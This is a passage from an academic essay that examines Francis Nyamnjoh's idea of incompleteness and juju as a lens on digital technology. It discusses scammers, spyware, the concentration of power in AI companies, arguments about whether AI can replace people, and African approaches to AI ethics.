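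Newell (2021), in *Decolonizing Science, Digitizing the Occult*, tests the idea on two cases. The first is a video that went viral in 2016 under the label #sciencemustfall. In it, students at the University of Cape Town criticised "Western" science and demanded a place in it for African knowledge, including witchcraft. Newell and Pype think viewers misunderstood a young woman's call to restart science on equal terms, and they describe the racist scorn that followed. The episode vividly shows a crowd forming at a distance to attack somebody. But the students were arguing about what a university should teach, so it provides little evidence of how anyone understands the internet.

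The second case is much better evidence. The *brouteurs* of Côte d'Ivoire are scammers who court people abroad on social media under false identities, persuade them to send money and then show off their wealth on their own accounts. Ivorians say that the *brouteurs* use occult means to seduce their victims. According to Newell and Pype, people believe the scams can work only through sorcery, in which the scammer gives up bodily vitality for power online. Here people use older ideas about action at a distance to explain what happens on a screen. But the case calls for caution, because neighbours have often suspected sorcery when a young man gets rich overnight, whether or not he used a computer, and fraud is an unusual use of the internet. Nyamnjoh's comparison would have stronger support if the same ideas were found among people who use their phones for ordinary purposes, such as selling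 tomatoes.

In his reply to Mbembe, Geschiere warns that such arguments can lead to culturalism, which treats a culture as a fixed thing outside history, "some sort of black box" that explains what people do and never needs explaining itself. This can feed identity politics that the scholar making the argument never intended. Geschiere also objects that flexible and hybrid ways of knowing are not peculiar to Africa. He cites Mongolian shamans, New Age movements in the West, and Melanesians who expect their ancestors to send them goods from Japan. He adds that not all African societies are open in this way. The Bamileke chiefdoms of western Cameroon have strict hierarchies, and a small elite guards secret knowledge on which the chiefs' power still depends.

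The first of these objections does not weaken Nyamnjoh's argument. Geschiere says so in a footnote, observing that Nyamnjoh sees incompleteness as a feature of human beings "not only in Africa but everywhere". The example of shamans in Mongolia supports a universal thesis, but it also raises the question of why a scholar should go to West and Central Africa in particular to learn it. Newell's bibliography includes "The Extended Mind", a 1998 paper in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued, without drawing on juju, that a forgetful man's notebook can be part of his memory.

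The Bamileke, who live in the French-speaking part of the same highlands, pose a more serious problem, even for the narrower claim Nyamnjoh made in 2023 about the Cameroon Grassfields. Their chiefs count against his statement that power is not "concentrated in the hands of a few" and that it comes and goes without warning. So does Mankon, where for years the king owned the only telephone. The Bamileke chiefs do not refute incompleteness, though, since a chief who relies on secret experts is hardly self-sufficient.

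The charge that the comparison freezes culture is half right. Nyamnjoh's healers with tablets and marabouts with websites are changing what they do, but in his account their beliefs stay the same and only the equipment is new. Geschiere has evidence that the equipment changes the beliefs. In the village hearings he attended, people always contested accusations of witchcraft, and an accuser could easily become a suspect. At a conference in Yaoundé in 2005, a friend of his showed a short film in which a girl denounced her elders as witches, and the audience, mostly students at a Catholic university, unanimously took her side. Mbembe later told Geschiere that the scene was staged, though the filmmaker denied it. Geschiere was shocked that nobody argued. The students were at a safe distance from the girl's village, and no one could accuse them in return. If he is right, video has made people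 more certain about witchcraft, and screens have already influenced the present-day African beliefs that a scholar might consult to understand screens.

Lee's essay suggests a solution. He cites Nyamnjoh among several scholars who interpret new technologies through African thought, but says he himself is looking for "endogenous" ideas rather than for indigeneity or otherness, a distinction he takes from the South African anthropologist Archie Mafeje. An endogenous idea can be understood as one that comes out of people's own situation, even if it is recent, partly borrowed or also found in Mongolia. Victoria Bernal's *Digitality and Decolonization* (2021), another reply to Mbembe, gives a reason of this sort for listening to Africans about digital life, which is that they have lived under colonisers, despots and states of exception. Nyamnjoh could defend his claim about juju in the same way,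 as something that particular people learned from dealing with dangerous neighbours and unreliable helpers. He would then have to say who learned it and when, as Geschiere does for Ms Menduga and Henrietta Nyamnjoh does for Mama Mangwi.

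## Power, algorithms and artificial intelligence

### Spyware, drones and the drummer

In his 2020 essay in Global Dialogue, under the heading "Juju: A necessary evil?", Nyamnjoh counts software designers among dangerous neighbours and calls their powers "phenomenal, growing, and disturbing". He also mentions the "surging potency" of algorithms, the rules in a program that determine, for example, which posts a person sees first. His fullest example is spyware, which a hacker can install on a smartphone from far away to read everything on it, including encrypted messages, and to control the microphone and camera without the owner's knowledge.

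Nyamnjoh compares the makers of spyware to a spirit medium who drums clients and protégés into "intoxicating frenzies of fearless overindulgence" while other people look on. The comparison doesn't suit spyware very well, because the medium's clients can hear the drum, while spyware is most useful when its target notices nothing. It fits social media much better, where an algorithm that rewards excitement can lead people to tell thousands of strangers things they would normally keep to themselves. The closest parallel to spyware in Tutuola is when the narrator of *The Palm-Wine Drinkard* turns into a lizard to spy on the Skull.

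Nyamnjoh's other example is the drone, a "good juju" that lets its owner affect people without going near them. He adds that jujus have hierarchies, as the rest of life does. The stronger someone's juju, the better their chances of seeing what others can't and of controlling other people. People can also combine jujus for greater effect. A police force with spyware, drones and a telephone company's records would be an example.

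These cases complicate the idea of self-extension. A woman's phone lets her hear her mother in another country, but if someone installs spyware on it, he can listen to her. The phone then extends them both, though his use of it harms her. A social media algorithm is less one-sided, since the user gets something to read and the company gets her attention. A person watched by a drone gets nothing from it and may never learn who was flying it. Nyamnjoh doesn't separate his examples in this way. He asks people to acknowledge what they owe to others, but it is hard to see what the person watched by a drone owes to its owner.

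### A race for stronger juju

Nyamnjoh hopes that people who accept their incompleteness will become humbler and more convivial, meaning readier to live with their dependence on one another. His remarks about hierarchy suggest that they might instead compete for stronger juju. If everyone is incomplete and a stronger juju gives its owner an advantage, someone who hears that a rival has acquired one has good reason to look for one stronger still, and the rival will reason the same way. Fear of coming second is enough to keep them competing, even if neither believes he will ever be complete.

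Nyamnjoh blames conquest on the illusion of completeness. This is surely true of some conquerors, but incompleteness gives people as good a reason to look for weapons as to look for friends. His explanation doesn't cover a race in which everybody knows that the lead is temporary. Such a race may be especially hard to stop, because nobody in it can imagine having enough.

Nyamnjoh's keynote address in *Reimagining African scholarship* (2024) compares scholars to people talking on charged smartphones. Each uses up battery, airtime and data, but the other person gains from the conversation and gives something back. In the discussion published with the address, an audience member raises a similar worry, asking whether conviviality can be one-sided and what happens if the exchange leaves one party completely drained.

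Nyamnjoh had expected the question. He answered that convivial scholarship doesn't ignore inequality, and that even CODESRIA, where he used to work, operates within "zero-sum games and entrenched hierarchies". He advised scholars to challenge bias at conferences and seminars, as feminists have done. This is sensible advice for a seminar, where people have to listen to each other, but it is less useful to someone with spyware on their phone, because whoever is spying on them has no reason to join the conversation.

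Nyamnjoh could make a better argument for humility. If power moves around, whoever has the strongest juju today may need the neighbours' help next year, so it would be prudent to treat them decently now. This could persuade even people who don't care about conviviality, but the argument works only if power does move around.

### Does power come and go?

In his 2020 essay, Nyamnjoh writes that power "comes and goes, often without warning". His reason is that even very powerful people keep looking for further extensions. That shows only that they are never satisfied. People who already have a great deal of power and keep adding to it may well end up with most of it.

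His claim fits Ms Menduga, the Maka healer who lost her reputation within two years. Her clients could go to someone else, and a rival healer didn't need much equipment. In the AI industry, by contrast, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models that the public can use, and a newcomer would need enormous data centres to compete with them. *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (Times Higher Education, 2026), by the film-maker and academic Agnieszka Piotrowska, describes the big technology companies as "technological empires". She argues that they extract data where older empires extracted raw materials, and that they centralise power and govern from elsewhere.

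Nyamnjoh is partly right even here. The leading companies often overtake one another, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. But when one company loses its lead to another, none of its power passes to a trader in Bamenda who uses a chatbot to write to her suppliers. What she can do with the chatbot does come and go without warning, since the company can change the model, raise the price or close her account.

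Nyamnjoh remarks in the keynote that people who live with power cuts discover how much a smartphone depends on being charged. In a July 2026 article summarised on Africa Is Country's *AI* page, Awonusi Ayomide Jesudamilare warns that electricity deals for the continent's new "AI factories" may create "private power islands inside public systems". If so, the data centres will have constant power while people with phones still face cuts.

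By 2024 Nyamnjoh himself was warning against monopoly. He told a questioner, "Privatisation, monopolisation, or immobilisation are dangerous", a warning he would hardly need to give if power always moved on by itself. In the keynote he also imagines a Skull who refuses to return the borrowed body parts and tells the lenders that they owe him. Nyamnjoh had successful scholars in mind, but the image fits even better an AI company that builds a model from what millions of people have written and then charges them to use it.

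### What Nyamnjoh has said about AI

Nyamnjoh has made few statements about AI, most no longer than a sentence. He includes AI in his 2020 list of technologies of self-extension but says nothing more about it there.

In the summary of his 2023 Frankfurt lectures, Nyamnjoh mentions "our growing ambivalence" about rapid advances in digital technologies, particularly AI. He asks how African ideas about interdependence might help with this ambivalence and with citizens' unease over migrants. He wants people to imagine a relationship with digital technologies that is free of "zero-sum superpower games of conquest, superiority and hierarchies", but he doesn't say who would have to give up this competition or why they would agree to.

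The publisher's description of the 2024 book, which the Frobenius Institute reproduces, also mentions ambivalence about AI. Igboin (2025), in *The illusion of limitlessness*, cites page 145 of the book for a warning about an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that even their creators cannot reliably control. The wording almost exactly matches "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Nyamnjoh was presumably quoting the letter. He had evidently noticed the fear of losing control of AI, but the quotation doesn't establish that he shares it or supports a pause.

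Nyamnjoh has also recommended using AI. In the discussion published with his 2024 keynote, he says that scholars should emulate "ChatGPT's effortless navigation of information networks" while remaining critical of its limitations. He also suggests that the Thabo Mbeki Foundation and several universities hold their consultations "in conversation with AI" as they try to revive Lovedale Press, a South African pioneer of publishing in isiXhosa that went bankrupt and stopped publishing in 2015. He doesn't explain what AI would contribute to these consultations.

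Nyamnjoh mentions AI again in his lecture to South African psychologists, *Incompleteness as a framework for convivial scholarship and practice in healing* (2024). He finds it "hardly surprising" that a World Health Organization summit on traditional medicine wanted to use AI to search data on remedies and pick out promising ones for scientific evaluation, and he raises no objection. Yet in the same lecture he criticises companies that turn indigenous medicines into tablets for profit. AI could help those companies find more medicines to take, so he would have had good reason to ask who would own the results.

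Nyamnjoh appears to have made no public statement about AI in 2025 or 2026 and to have taken no position on AI safety or regulation. Given his general views, he could support strict rules as a defence against monopoly, or oppose them if he thought they protected the leading companies.

### Can an incomplete machine replace a person?

Benson Igboin, a Nigerian scholar of religion, draws a much bolder conclusion from incompleteness. He argues that humans and technology are both incomplete and still developing, so the transhumanist hope of escaping all limits is an illusion. His article in the theological journal *Verbum et Ecclesia* discusses the work of Cornel du Toit, a South African writer on science and religion. In 2019 Du Toit distinguished between narrow AI, which performs particular tasks, general AI, which would think for itself, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human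 abilities. He worried that machines might come to manage people as objects, but concluded that they could not replace people, and Igboin agrees.

Igboin relies heavily on the fact that machines need upgrades. A machine that needs an upgrade has limits, and even one that could upgrade itself would have had shortcomings to correct. This is a reasonable argument that machines are not limitless, but a machine can replace a person without being limitless. It only has to be good enough at what the person did. Cars replaced horses even though cars need constant maintenance. Igboin also thinks that humans are incomplete, so the incompleteness of machines cannot be what gives humans the advantage.

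The advantage has to come from consciousness, which Igboin thinks humans have and machines lack. He writes that only humans know they are incomplete. Nyamnjoh is an odd choice of support for this argument, since he describes Tutuola's universe as one where consciousness can inhabit objects. Igboin rules out conscious machines in advance, which a reader who took that picture seriously could not do.

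Igboin's examples are also out of date. The closest thing to general intelligence that he discusses is Sophia, a humanoid robot that delivers prepared answers with matching facial expressions. He also cites a 2022 paper by Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman for the view that AI, unlike animals, cannot improvise with whatever its surroundings offer. As of late 2026, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and so already help to build their own successors, whereas Igboin assumed that machines would need humans to upgrade them.

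If "replace" means doing someone's job, his conclusion is therefore already false for some jobs. He may care more about another meaning, since he ends by reassuring believers that AI cannot take their place in relation to God. Mathematical proofs and computer programs are irrelevant to that claim. To support it, he would need a theological argument that didn't apply equally to everything incomplete.

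### Incompleteness in AI ethics

The EthicsLab at the University of Cape Town makes the fullest practical use of Nyamnjoh's ideas. This research group, linked to Groote Schuur Hospital, studies the ethics of new health technologies and bases its work on incompleteness and conviviality as he describes them in the 2024 book. Its members regard ethics as composite, because it draws on different kinds of knowledge and experience, and as never finished. They also regard it as political, because it and relations of power shape each other.

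Nyamnjoh and the bioethicist Jantina de Vries jointly coordinate the lab's project on incompleteness, funded by the Wellcome Trust, so the lab's work is not an independent endorsement. In his interview with Mohan, he recalls that they wrote the proposal together, combining her knowledge of biomedical ethics with his knowledge of the humanities and social sciences.

De Vries told Piotrowska that data workers in Kenya need proper protection, psychological support and stable employment, but also that many of them have few other ways to earn a living. Her remarks show what a political approach can add, because mutual dependence alone would be a poor guide to this case. The technology companies and the workers depend on each other, but a worker with no other job to go to needs the company far more than the company needs any one worker.

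Other writers have gone further in applying incompleteness to AI. *Techno-Ethics and Feminist AI* (Thiel, 2026) introduces a series of blog posts that grew out of a workshop in Copenhagen. In one of them, Mpho Primus and Siri Lamoureaux argue that large language models flatten African languages, in which meaning depends on relationships and context. They want developers to work with communities and stop trying to capture a whole language. Their proposal is more definite than anything Nyamnjoh has said about AI. It also bears on his suggestion for Lovedale, because anyone reviving an isiXhosa press in conversation with AI should first find out how well the AI handles isiXhosa.

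Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh of the EthicsLab warns about such borrowings. In *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, a philosophy seminar abstract, he objects that debates about AI often reduce Africa's contribution to Ubuntu, a philosophy of interdependence and communal harmony. He is a different author from Francis Nyamnjoh, though he commented on drafts of the 2024 book. He argues that invoking Ubuntu may make AI ethics look more African but "risks tokenism if uncritically applied". He wants scholars to use it to shift power and to examine systemic inequality. In July 2026, he and Scott Timcke wrote in *Africa Is a Country* about the stories that people tell about Africa's AI future. According to the article's summary, these stories will decide "who gets to shape the future and who is shaped by it".

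The University of Cape Town's *Ethics Washing* (2024) makes a related criticism of a paper on genome editing whose authors claimed that participants in a South African study naturally drew on Ubuntu values. *Ethics Washing* objects that this confuses where people live with how they think.

Both criticisms also apply to incompleteness, since Francis Nyamnjoh too speaks for a whole region, including the Bamileke chiefs Geschiere describes. Incompleteness is somewhat easier to defend than Ubuntu because Nyamnjoh presents it as true of everybody, so nobody has to prove that it is distinctively African. But this also makes the idea very easy to accept. AI companies can readily agree that their products are incomplete, and they already warn customers that chatbots make mistakes.

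Piotrowska ends her article by calling for an AI ethics with "solidarity, memory and incompleteness at its core", but an engineer who wanted to follow this would not know what to change. Nyamnjoh's idea of indebtedness would be harder to adopt in name only, because a company that admitted a debt to the people whose writing and labour went into its models would soon have to say what it intended to do for them.
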